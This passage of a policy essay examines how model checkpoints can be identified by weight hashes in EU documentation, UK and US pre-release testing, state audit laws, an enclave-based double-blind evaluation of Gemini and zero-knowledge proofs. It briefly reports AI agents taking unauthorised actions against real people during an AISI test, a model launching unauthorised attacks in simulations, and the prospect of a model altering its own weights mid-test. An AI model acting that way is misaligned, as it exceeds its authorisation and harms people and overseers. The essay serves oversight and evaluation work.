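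Whether the change is a substantial modification depends on whether the ranking still meets the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy, and the company can find out only by testing again. To know that it needs to test, it must first know that the model has changed. But the model's name and address are still the same, and the documentation form would not give the company a hash even if Example Labs had recorded one. The company's contract could provide for a fixed version of Heron, at a price, or require notice before each change, but the company would still be relying on Example Labs to honor the contract.

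### Whether hosted services should supply a hash

The Commission could close part of the gap without new legislation, because Article 53 allows it to amend Annex XI by a delegated act, a kind of secondary rule, in response to technological developments. An amendment could require providers of hosted models to submit a hash of each checkpoint in a prescribed format, along with its service addresses and the dates it went into and out of use.

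A hash doesn't reveal a model's weights, which providers might want to protect as trade secrets. The AI Office can already request the number of weights, the amount of training data and the training computation, each to two significant figures, and a competitor would learn more from those figures than from hashes. To protect sensitive details, the form gives national authorities and downstream providers only a range for the number of weights. The AI Office could likewise keep the hashes to itself and tell downstream companies only that a checkpoint had changed.

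Confidentiality is a more serious problem when an official checks a hash, because the official needs access to the files, and any access to the servers that hold them is a security risk for the provider. A secure enclave could compute the hash without showing the official the weights, but it would need to run on the machines that serve users.

Computing hashes takes too little work to be a strong objection. At the speed used earlier, a provider of a two-terabyte model with 17 releases a year would need less than ten hours of machine time to hash them all, though it may well have more checkpoints than releases. If it runs each release in four compressed forms and tries three variants of each on different users, it will have 204 hashes a year, which fit in about 6.5 kilobytes. The AI industry also has its own reasons to build the hashing tools. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry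 group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes that developers sign their models so that users can verify where they came from.

The main burden would come from attaching other duties to each new hash. If all 204 checkpoints needed a full risk assessment, the provider would have to complete four a week and would probably delay useful fixes. A sensible rule would require the provider to log every checkpoint but assess only material changes, as the code does now. The AI Office could then pick a few unassessed checkpoints from the log and ask why the provider considered each change immaterial.

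A stronger objection is that nobody outside the company can check whether a hosted service is using the weights behind the submitted hash. This is true, and it makes the hash much less useful to the public than it would be for a downloadable model. The hash is still useful to the AI Office because it commits the company to specific weights on a known date. After an incident, Example Labs would have to produce weights that match f06b or admit that its entry was false, and supplying false information carries a fine. The AI Office could also use the hash as a reference value in an inspection, or in any of the technical checks that connect weights to answers. These benefits seem to justify ten hours of computing a year.

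## Testing before release and independent audits in the United States and Britain

The EU's rules rely mainly on reports that developers write about their own models. In Britain and the United States, government institutes also test some models before release. They do this by agreement with the developers, so the developers largely decide what the testers can learn about a model's identity.

### What evaluators receive

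The two main institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes CAISI's work as based on voluntary agreements and mostly about national security risks, such as cyberattacks. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists voluntary collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic and partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, also gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hatheway adds that evaluators without such a relationship with a developer often can't get full access.

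An evaluator with early access usually sends requests to a checkpoint on the developer's servers, much as a customer would, though the developer may have lifted some restrictions. Because the weights stay with the developer, the evaluator can't compute their hash and knows the checkpoint only by the developer's label.

Those labels can be imprecise. In November 2024, AISI and its US counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's "upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet". They added "upgraded" because Anthropic had given the new model the same name as the one it replaced. Programmers could tell the two apart by a date that Anthropic added to the model's technical name. A dated name is more precise than a product name, but the company still assigns it.

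*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, identifies its models more carefully than most papers do. It calls one of its four models "Claude Opus 4.5 Preview" and explains that this was a snapshot (another word for a checkpoint) from before the release of Opus 4.5, so readers can see that the results don't come from the released model. But a developer may save many snapshots before a release, and "Preview" could refer to any of them.

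The problem is easier to solve for models whose weights anyone can download, because an evaluator that runs such a model on its own machines can print the hash of the weights in its report. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed one of these models, Kimi K3, in 2026.

Developers publish their own test results in documents called system cards, but it can be hard to match these results to a version of a model. For *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collected cybersecurity scores from OpenAI's system cards. It found that OpenAI sometimes reported several scores for one model on different cards, and it used the most recent. That is sensible for a chart, but a reader can't tell from a product name and two scores whether the model changed, the test changed, or the second run happened to go better.

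### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave selected companies access so they could find flaws in their own software. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which UK AISI published the same month, included a test called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

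In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that "a newer checkpoint" of Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had never completed Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that its estimates of the most advanced models' capabilities can change meaningfully with later iterations of the same model.

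The doubling on The Last Ones is weak evidence that the two checkpoints differ. Together they succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the newer one would get 6 or more of those 9 successes by chance about 18% of the time, and a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result points the same way and is a little stronger. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the newer one would get all three successes by chance about 11% of the time.

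AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in success rate from 30% to 60% at the 5% significance level. It allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so the 80 attempts could use 8 billion tokens. Comparing test scores therefore takes a lot of computation and is an unreliable way to tell whether two checkpoints differ. Comparing the checkpoints' hashes would show this immediately, though not which checkpoint was the better attacker.

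Neither of AISI's two reports gives an identifier for the checkpoint tested. The April report gives the product's name and announcement date, so a reader might assume that AISI tested the announced model. Epoch AI distinguishes an "early" version, which was an internal checkpoint, from a much stronger "April" version, which Anthropic gave to the selected companies on 7 April. Epoch attributes the results AISI published in May to the April version. If that is right, the results AISI published in April came from an earlier checkpoint than the one the companies were using.

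The mix-up affected a public argument in which some commentators had said that Mythos Preview was no better at cyberattacks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Epoch, this was close to true of the early version, which some organisations had tested, but not of the April version. Some of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models. Both sides could cite real scores for "Mythos Preview", and an identifier next to each score would have shown sooner that the scores came from different weights.

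A smaller discrepancy in the GPT-5.5 results is still unexplained. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May report gives 3 of 10. AISI may have run the test again, corrected an error or received a newer checkpoint. The difference of one success is not statistically significant, but readers can't tell from the two figures whether the weights had changed.

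### Testing with the safeguards off

Developers often add classifiers to a model, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. An evaluator who leaves them on may learn mostly about the classifiers. OpenAI says that AISI disabled the cyber classifiers of GPT-5.6 Sol in one test to measure the model's underlying capability. Measuring this is reasonable because anyone who stole the weights could run them without the classifiers, and users sometimes find ways around classifiers.

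Customers, however, get a different system from the one AISI tested. During that test, agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and on another developer's model took action against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI later stressed that the configurations it tested were not commercially available and did not reflect ordinary public use.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is a similar case. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The news site The Next Web reported that AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The tested system could therefore have differed from the public one in its classifiers, and also in its weights if OpenAI changed them before release.

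A hash could rule out a change in the weights but would not show that the classifiers were missing. A report on such a test therefore needs to record the classifiers separately, and preferably include results with and without them.

The same weights can also produce different responses for different users without any outside filter. According to its safety overview, OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. The same checkpoint could therefore answer a request from an evaluator with an ordinary account and refuse it from one with a flagged account. A record of the test would also have to include this setting.

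Test results also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. In one of its test suites, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what recent models can do. Two evaluators testing the same checkpoint with different limits could accurately report quite different abilities.

### Executive Order 14409

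President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

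The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

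The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Suppose a developer gives the government a checkpoint on 1 June, then releases the model to its partners on 1 July and to the public on 22 July. If it produces a new version every three weeks, it could make two more before the public release. The partners' job is to find problems, so their findings might prompt some of the changes.

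The order doesn't require anyone to record which checkpoint the government examined or to compare it with the released model. It also doesn't specify whether a decision that a model is covered extends to later checkpoints. A developer might ask about an early checkpoint, learn that it falls below the threshold, and then train it further. Or the government might keep treating a model as covered after the developer has removed the ability that worried officials.

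The Washington Times (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. A longer period allows more thorough tests but also gives the developer more time to change the model. At one new version every three weeks, the developer would produce about four after the tested checkpoint in 90 days, compared with one in 30 days. To keep up, the government could ask for each new checkpoint during the review, but it would then need a way to track them.

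The framework might contain such a rule, but the public can't check. In August, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) said that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised it in August and still hadn't published it. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that the order gave no public definition of a covered model and objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation wants federally funded research centres to act as outside assessors.

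De Mooy writes that, days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. She argues that the government can keep technical findings secret while disclosing that a review took place, how long it took and how it ended. She also wants reviews to detect material changes made to a model after training.

According to De Mooy, the government can create incentives that allow companies to say that their models completed the review. The NSA could support such claims by publishing a statement that it had reviewed the files with a certain hash between two dates, without revealing anything about its tests or the results. Without the hash, a customer who read that a model had "completed federal review" couldn't tell which version the claim referred to.

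### A standards body, embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new body to test the most advanced models. According to TechCentral, he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for it, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

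Whether a deployment was legal would then depend on which checkpoint had been tested. If a developer passed with one checkpoint and released another, somebody would have to decide whether the released model had passed. As TechCentral describes the scheme, flaws found after release would be patched. A patch to a classifier leaves the model's weights unchanged, but a patch that retrains the model produces new, untested weights. The body would need different rules for the two kinds of patch, and probably an emergency route like Nevada's for slot machines.

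Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models. In September he also called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed itself to this and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could hash the files loaded for a test and compare them with hashes of the files on the servers on release day, which AISI can't do through an interface. They would also be present for late changes and could ask the engineers what each one was for. All of this depends on how much access the companies grant. An evaluator who can read reports but not enter the serving system would still have to take the company's word that the files match.

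On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers:

- controls on models during training and deployment, for instance to stop them from breaking into computers
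- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor who assesses the same thing independently
- a committee of independent directors that reviews the audits and has problems fixed

The administration met the companies again in early December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by 31 January 2027.

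These auditors will examine a company's controls rather than evaluate its models. An auditor might check that a monitoring program raises an alarm when a model tries to reach a forbidden network. That finding can remain useful after the company changes the weights, because the monitor is separate from the model. But a newer model may behave in ways the monitor misses, so an audit report should at least state which checkpoints were running during the audit.

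The accord could also help identify models more directly. If a company included its log of deployed checkpoints in its controls, the auditor could hash the stored files for a few entries and compare the results with the log. The public descriptions of the accord don't mention checkpoints, but the companies have until the end of January to put minimum standards for their controls in place and could include such a log.

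### State laws and bills

California's SB 53 became law in 2025. Under its approach, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can then verify the companies' claims. Like New York's RAISE Act, SB 53 requires transparency reports on new or substantially modified models. In these reports, large developers must describe how far outside evaluators were involved.

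SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, so it doesn't require any auditor to record which checkpoint was tested. A large developer that used outside evaluators has to mention them, but it doesn't have to say whether they tested the released weights or a checkpoint from two months earlier. A developer could meet this part of the law by writing that AISI had tested the model. Readers would then know no more about which version was tested than they do from AISI's April report on Mythos Preview.

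Two other California bills concern auditors. SB 813 would have state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in Illinois, which has SB 315, and in New York.

Certification, registration and audits don't by themselves tie a finding to particular weights. A registered auditor can truthfully report that a company followed its safety procedures all year without having examined any checkpoint. The problem is greater when a model itself is certified, because the model may change while the certificate is still valid. Whether SB 813, AB 1405 or SB 315 would require an auditor to name the checkpoint, or to audit the model again after release, depends on their detailed wording and on any rules that agencies write under them.

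A short clause could require auditors to record the hash of the model files they test, in a format set by the state, and require the developer to declare on the day of release whether the deployed files have the same hash. A second clause could give auditors the right to check that declaration.

### A hash in every evaluation report

Suppose Example Labs, the invented company from earlier, gives an evaluator access to Heron 2.0 a month before release. As before, the hashes are shortened.

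| Days before release | Event | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | The evaluator starts testing | 5d19 |
| 14 | Example Labs retrains the model to fix a weakness the evaluator found | a8e2 |
| 5 | Example Labs compresses the model to save money | 13cb |
| 0 | Release | 13cb |

The evaluator's report is about 5d19, but the public uses 13cb. If the report refers only to "Heron 2.0", readers will probably assume that they are the same. This can happen without any dishonesty. The retraining was even a success for the evaluator, because it fixed a weakness that the test had exposed.

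Developers can fairly object that late changes like these are routine. If a rule had frozen the weights when testing began, the released model would still have had the weakness. Requiring a full new evaluation after every change would be nearly as bad, because if an evaluation takes three weeks, the two later checkpoints would add six weeks, and each evaluation might find something else to fix.

But this is an objection to compulsory retesting. Recording the hash of each checkpoint takes little computing and doesn't delay the release. The report could then state that the evaluator had tested 5d19 and that Example Labs had then retrained and compressed the model before release. Customers could decide how much weight to give the results, and the evaluator would hear about the changes in time to decide whether to test again.

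A partial retest is often sensible. The evaluator can repeat the tests that a change is most likely to affect, such as the ones that revealed the weakness, and a few tests of dangerous abilities. But as the Mythos Preview figures illustrate, ten attempts per checkpoint would usually be too few to confirm a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. A short retest can rule out only a very large change, so an evaluator who finds nothing should say how big a change the test could have missed.

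Evaluators who work through an interface can't compute the hash, so Example Labs would have to supply it, and could supply the hash of some other checkpoint. Evaluators can reduce this risk by saving the model's answers to a set of harmless questions during the test, and later putting the same questions to the public service. Large differences would be a reason to ask what had changed, but they wouldn't prove a substitution, and small differences might go unnoticed. Even an unverified hash is better than a name, because it commits Example Labs to particular files that it would have to produce in an investigation.

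Developers that don't want to publish their hashes can give them to the evaluator in confidence, or publish a cryptographic commitment and open it only to a regulator. The evaluator can then publish one of three statements: that the developer declares it released the tested weights, that the developer changed the weights and the evaluator repeated some tests, or that the developer changed the weights and nobody tested the result. Any of these would be more informative than AISI's April report on Mythos Preview, and none would reveal a trade secret.

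The hash also has to come with a list of the test conditions: which classifiers were on, the system prompt, the account settings and the token limit. For Astra, the classifier entry would probably matter more to most readers than the hash, because it would show that the public system has protections that AISI had switched off. For Mythos Preview, the hash would matter more, because the confusion was about which weights people had tested.

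This makes a good case for recording a hash and the test conditions in every evaluation report, but a much weaker one for retesting every checkpoint. The hash would be more useful if evaluators could compute it themselves, but they, or software they trust, would need access to the files. Developers are reluctant to allow that because they fear losing the weights. Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train the model to answer them. In 2026 a group of organisations tried to protect both sides by running a confidential evaluation of a Gemini model inside an enclave.

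## The 2026 double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, and without Google seeing their questions. The evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched that January, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They ran the tests inside an enclave on Google's cloud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The enclave could also have hashed the model's files to record exactly which weights the evaluators tested.

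### Secret questions and secret weights

An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's online interface has to send every question in readable form. The developer may promise not to keep the questions, but a forgotten log can still end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the pilot's technical report, cites work by Ruijie Xu and others on 31 models. According to the report, that work found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the models.

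Leaks are especially damaging to a safety test. If a developer trained its model to refuse 1,000 leaked test requests, the model could get a perfect score and still answer the same requests when they were reworded.

Alternatively, the developer could give the evaluator the weights, but these are expensive to produce, contain trade secrets and could be dangerous if stolen. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of enclave services, points out that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. Protecting both sides is usually called *mutual privacy*, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods are particularly bad at protecting the evaluator.

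### An enclave with two users

Enclaves were a solution to a simpler problem, that of a customer who rents a computer from a cloud company they don't trust. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key. It signs its attestation, here a hash of the loaded software, with another key, which it derives from secrets the manufacturer burned into the chip.

In a double-blind evaluation, the enclave has two users who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a short program that takes their two numbers, outputs only who is richer, and then deletes everything. They check that the enclave has loaded this program and then send in their numbers.

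In the millionaires example, both sides can read the whole program. But Google's code for running Gemini contains trade secrets, and an evaluator may want to hide its grading method. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list allows adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not sending data over a network. A program called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the list when a party submits its code. The evaluator then knows, without reading Google's hidden code, that it can't send the questions anywhere.

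The process runs on PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, and has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator prepares its questions and grading code, and the two agree to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This brings only one extra power, which is to switch it off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
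4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, the parties can exchange fake versions of the model and the questions to develop against.
5. Each party uploads its real code and private files.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, with any redactions, and approves it.
7. After both approvals, the enclave runs the evaluation and sends the results to whichever parties they have chosen.

The signed hash is useful only to someone who knows what value to expect. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the enclave's software from public source code and get the same hash, as with the repeatable builds that let doubters check a voting system. Each party also sends the enclave a fresh random number that must appear in the signed report. This number prevents anyone from reusing an old report, like the key that Nevada's inspectors chose for a slot machine.

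### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined had tried an earlier version of this process in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which involved no real secrets. GPT-2, which anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 graphics chip on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that verified it.

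The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The participants spent only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the files to enter the enclave, the model to run and the results to come back. They spent most of the rest preparing and approving the code. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which did no harm with GPT-2, but a developer may want to hide its own model's architecture.

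### What the evaluators tested in 2026

In the Gemini pilot, AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how models respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute then ran its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

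Google streamed the weights into a virtual machine with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. AVERI encrypted its prompts, then decrypted the answers and graded them itself. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. The answers need protection too, because they often reveal the prompts.

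Nobody published a score from the evaluation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The technical report doesn't give the number of prompts, and it refers to both versions 1.0 and 1.4 of the benchmark without explaining the difference.

The public result is therefore that the procedure can be carried out, and the evidence comes from the participants. The technical report has thirty authors, all from organisations that took part, and half list Google as an affiliation. AVERI took no payment for the work, according to MINT Research, but it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

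The pilot also fell short of its design because it kept some of Google's proprietary functions. Running Gemini entirely on functions from open-source libraries would have taken too much engineering. The parties therefore could not inspect all the code or restrict it to the approved list, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

Larger models will be harder to test this way, because they need many linked chips. Trask and colleagues plan to try encrypted clusters next. According to the report on the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could leak proprietary information about a model.

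### Whether anyone identified the weights

The signed hash that Trask and colleagues describe covers the software in the enclave, from the firmware up to the application. In their seven steps, the parties request this hash before Google uploads Gemini's weights. Trask and colleagues do not report a hash of the weights, or any check that connected them to the public Gemini service. AVERI could therefore check much of the software that would run the model, but according to the published account, it had to trust Google about which model it was.

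The technical report speculates that if a highly advanced model tried to alter its own weights during a test, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the test would stop. This would work only if the hash included the weights and the enclave kept recomputing it while the model ran. But the enclave in the report hashes each layer of software only once, as that layer loads.

The approved list of functions doesn't solve this problem either, because it limits where data can go but not which model produces the answers. A developer could use only permitted arithmetic and still run a more cautious checkpoint than the one it sells, or load two checkpoints and a rule for choosing between them. I see no sign that Google did anything like this, and it had little reason to, because the test had no published score.

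AVERI knew less about the system it was testing than an evaluator who uses the public service does. That evaluator reveals its questions, but the answers come from a system that the public can also use. AVERI tested a copy that Google had loaded for the evaluation, and the technical report doesn't mention whether the copy included the public service's filters or standing instructions.

The technical report gives only the model's product name, which doesn't identify the version tested. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* describes a preview version from June 2025, and Google announced the stable version that July. The technical report also doesn't state whether AVERI and Singapore's institute tested the same weights.

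Hashing the weights would have answered that last question with little computation. If the weights fitted into the chip's 80 GB of memory, a program hashing a gigabyte per second would have needed at most 80 seconds. The enclave could have computed the hash before the first test question and attached it to the results. AVERI and the Singapore institute could then have compared their hashes, and a regulator could later have asked Google to produce the matching files.

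To keep outsiders from using the hash to track its versions, Google could have mixed the same secret random value into both hashes. The reviewers would still have needed to check that the chip was using the hashed files, as in an on-site inspection.

### An enclave for the deployed model

A hash attached to the results would identify the model that AVERI tested, but not the model that the public uses. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits, the enclave prototype described at the beginning, to link the tested model to the one in public use.

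During the audit, the enclave hashes the weights, the test code and the test questions. It then signs a statement that ties these hashes to the score, and the statement goes into a public log. When the provider later loads the model into another enclave to serve users, that enclave checks the weights against the statement in the log.

A user who gets a harmful answer can show a regulator the signed record that comes with it, as evidence that the audit missed something. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the same kind of record in court after an accident to prove that the car was running the audited model.

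| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot | Attestable Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
| Test questions | Five rows of public data | Private prompts | Public benchmarks |
| Enclave | H100 on Microsoft's cloud | H100 on Google's cloud | Ordinary processors on Amazon's cloud |
| Hash of the weights tied to the result | None reported | None reported | Yes |
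| Check on the model users reach | None reported | None reported | Part of the design |

The prototype is weaker evidence about secrecy because the weights and benchmarks were already public, so no company had to decide whether to trust it with a valuable model.

The signatures also protect only the users who check them. A provider could still run an unaudited model on ordinary machines, and its answers would lack a valid signature. In practice, users would need software that rejects such answers, much as a browser warns about an insecure site.

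### The cost of computing and of review

The prototype produced only 1.84 tokens per second in the enclave, compared with 2.04 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and 202 on a graphics chip. Most of the slowdown therefore came from using ordinary processors rather than a graphics chip.

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip. But in their price table, 21.7 is the cost of ordinary processors without an enclave relative to the graphics chip. By the same prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The comparison isn't exact, because the graphics chip ran an uncompressed version of the model.

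Suppose an audit gives the model 12,000 prompts and each answer is 200 tokens long. At the prototype's speed and prices, one enclave would take 15 days and cost about $139. The graphics chip would take a little over three hours and cost about $3. An auditor could accept that difference, especially by dividing the work among several machines, but a provider with millions of users could not.

Enclaves on graphics chips should have much less overhead, but estimates vary widely. Trask and colleagues give a figure of less than 5%, which they took from a 2023 Nvidia publication rather than measuring it in the pilot. Guo and colleagues reported about 20% for the same chip. Schnabl and colleagues thought that a finished version of their system might have an overhead of about five times on such chips. An overhead of 20% would make little difference to an evaluation, but a provider that ran its whole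 service in enclaves would incur it on every answer.

For now, the main burden is people's time, since legal agreements and code review delayed both OpenMined trials more than computing did. The 2026 report doesn't quantify this burden in hours or money. It could matter more as audits become compulsory. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits, according to MINT Research.

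A provider that retrains its model every three weeks might not need a new code review each time. If the architecture stays the same, the approved code can load the new weights, and only the hash of the weights changes. The hash is still needed because approving the code alone would cover every checkpoint that the code can run.

### The chip maker, the host and the reviewers

Users of an enclave must trust the companies that made its chips, which in the pilot were Intel and Nvidia. If the secrets in a chip leaked, or a manufacturer mishandled its certification keys, an attacker could forge a signed report. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed-source, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud company to use them against one victim.

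Researchers have nevertheless broken enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that used side channels (clues such as timing), malicious interrupts and tricks with how a computer addresses its memory. Manufacturers can fix some flaws, and an attestation shows whether the enclave has the fixed version, but it can't reveal a flaw that nobody has reported.

The host was a bigger problem in this pilot because Google was both the cloud company and the model's developer, so AVERI was trying to keep its questions secret from the owner of the machine. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to conspire to break them, and have little reason to do so. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because that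 requires private signing keys.

Google has good reasons not to cheat. It offers the same kind of enclave to other cloud customers, and getting caught would probably harm it far more than a set of test questions would benefit it. But a double-blind evaluation is meant to rely less on such reasons. The evaluator could ask to use another company's cloud, as in the 2024 trial, though Google might not want to put its weights in a competitor's data centre. A more modest improvement would be to have someone other than Google verify the attestation.

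Both sides depend on the people who review the code, because an enclave will run a flawed program and the signed hash will still be correct. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, so it had to trust that the unseen part neither leaked the prompts nor changed the answers.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that everyone can choose which one to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal because a thief needs to break only one enclave. Rival governments would find that risk especially hard to accept. Cryptographic proofs that need no trusted hardware avoid this trade-off, but they require far more computation.

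## Proving that an answer came from the certified model

An enclave lets a company and an auditor keep secrets from each other, but both have to trust the chip's maker. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for that trust. With them, a company can prove to an auditor that its hidden model meets a requirement, and later prove to a customer that an answer came from the same model.

### An insurer's audit, step by step

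Suppose a car insurer sets premiums with a model that it wants to hide from competitors, and the regulator requires the model to treat women and men alike. The insurer could cheat by showing the auditor a fair model and quoting prices from a biased one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* calls this "fairwashing". Luck and colleagues describe the usual workflow for guarding against such a switch, using the example of an insurer whose model decides claims. The version below applies to prices instead, and the insurer commits to its model before it sees the test data.

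1. The insurer finishes its model m, draws a random value r and publishes the commitment c = Hash(m‖r).
2. The auditor sends a test file of 5,000 invented customers, each listed once as a man and once as a woman. The model passes if at most 50 of them get two quotes that are more than 2% apart.
3. The insurer runs the model on the file and finds 31 such customers. It sends the auditor a proof that the model passed, and the auditor signs c.
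4. A customer asks for a quote. The insurer sends her the price, $612, and a proof that the model behind c produced it. Her software checks the proof and the auditor's signature.

The audit proof establishes that the insurer knows an m and an r for which

Hash(m‖r) = c and gaps(m, T) ≤ 50,

where T is the test file and gaps counts the customers whose two quotes are too far apart. The customer's proof establishes that the insurer knows an m and an r for which

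Hash(m‖r) = c and m(x) = $612,

where x stands for her details. Because the commitment is binding, the insurer has to use the same m in both proofs.

| | Sees | Doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The commitment, the test file, and whether the model passed | The weights, the number 31, the test customers' quotes |
| Regulator | The signed commitment, the rule, and any proofs that others pass on | The weights |
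| Customer | Her details, her price, her proof and the signed commitment | The weights, other customers' details and prices |

If the audit proof is a self-contained file, the regulator can check it years later without relying on the auditor. Some proofs instead require a live exchange of questions and answers, which convinces only the person asking.

A valid proof shows a customer which model set her price, so she doesn't need to know what other models the insurer runs. But this protects only customers who get a proof and check it. The insurer could use another model to set prices for customers who are unlikely to ask for a proof.

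The proof covers only the calculation inside the model. If the insurer's records wrongly list two accidents for the customer, the proof will still be valid but the price will be too high, so her software has to show her the details the model used. It also has to compare the proved price with the one in the contract, in case the insurer added a surcharge afterwards.

### ZKAudit and the training data

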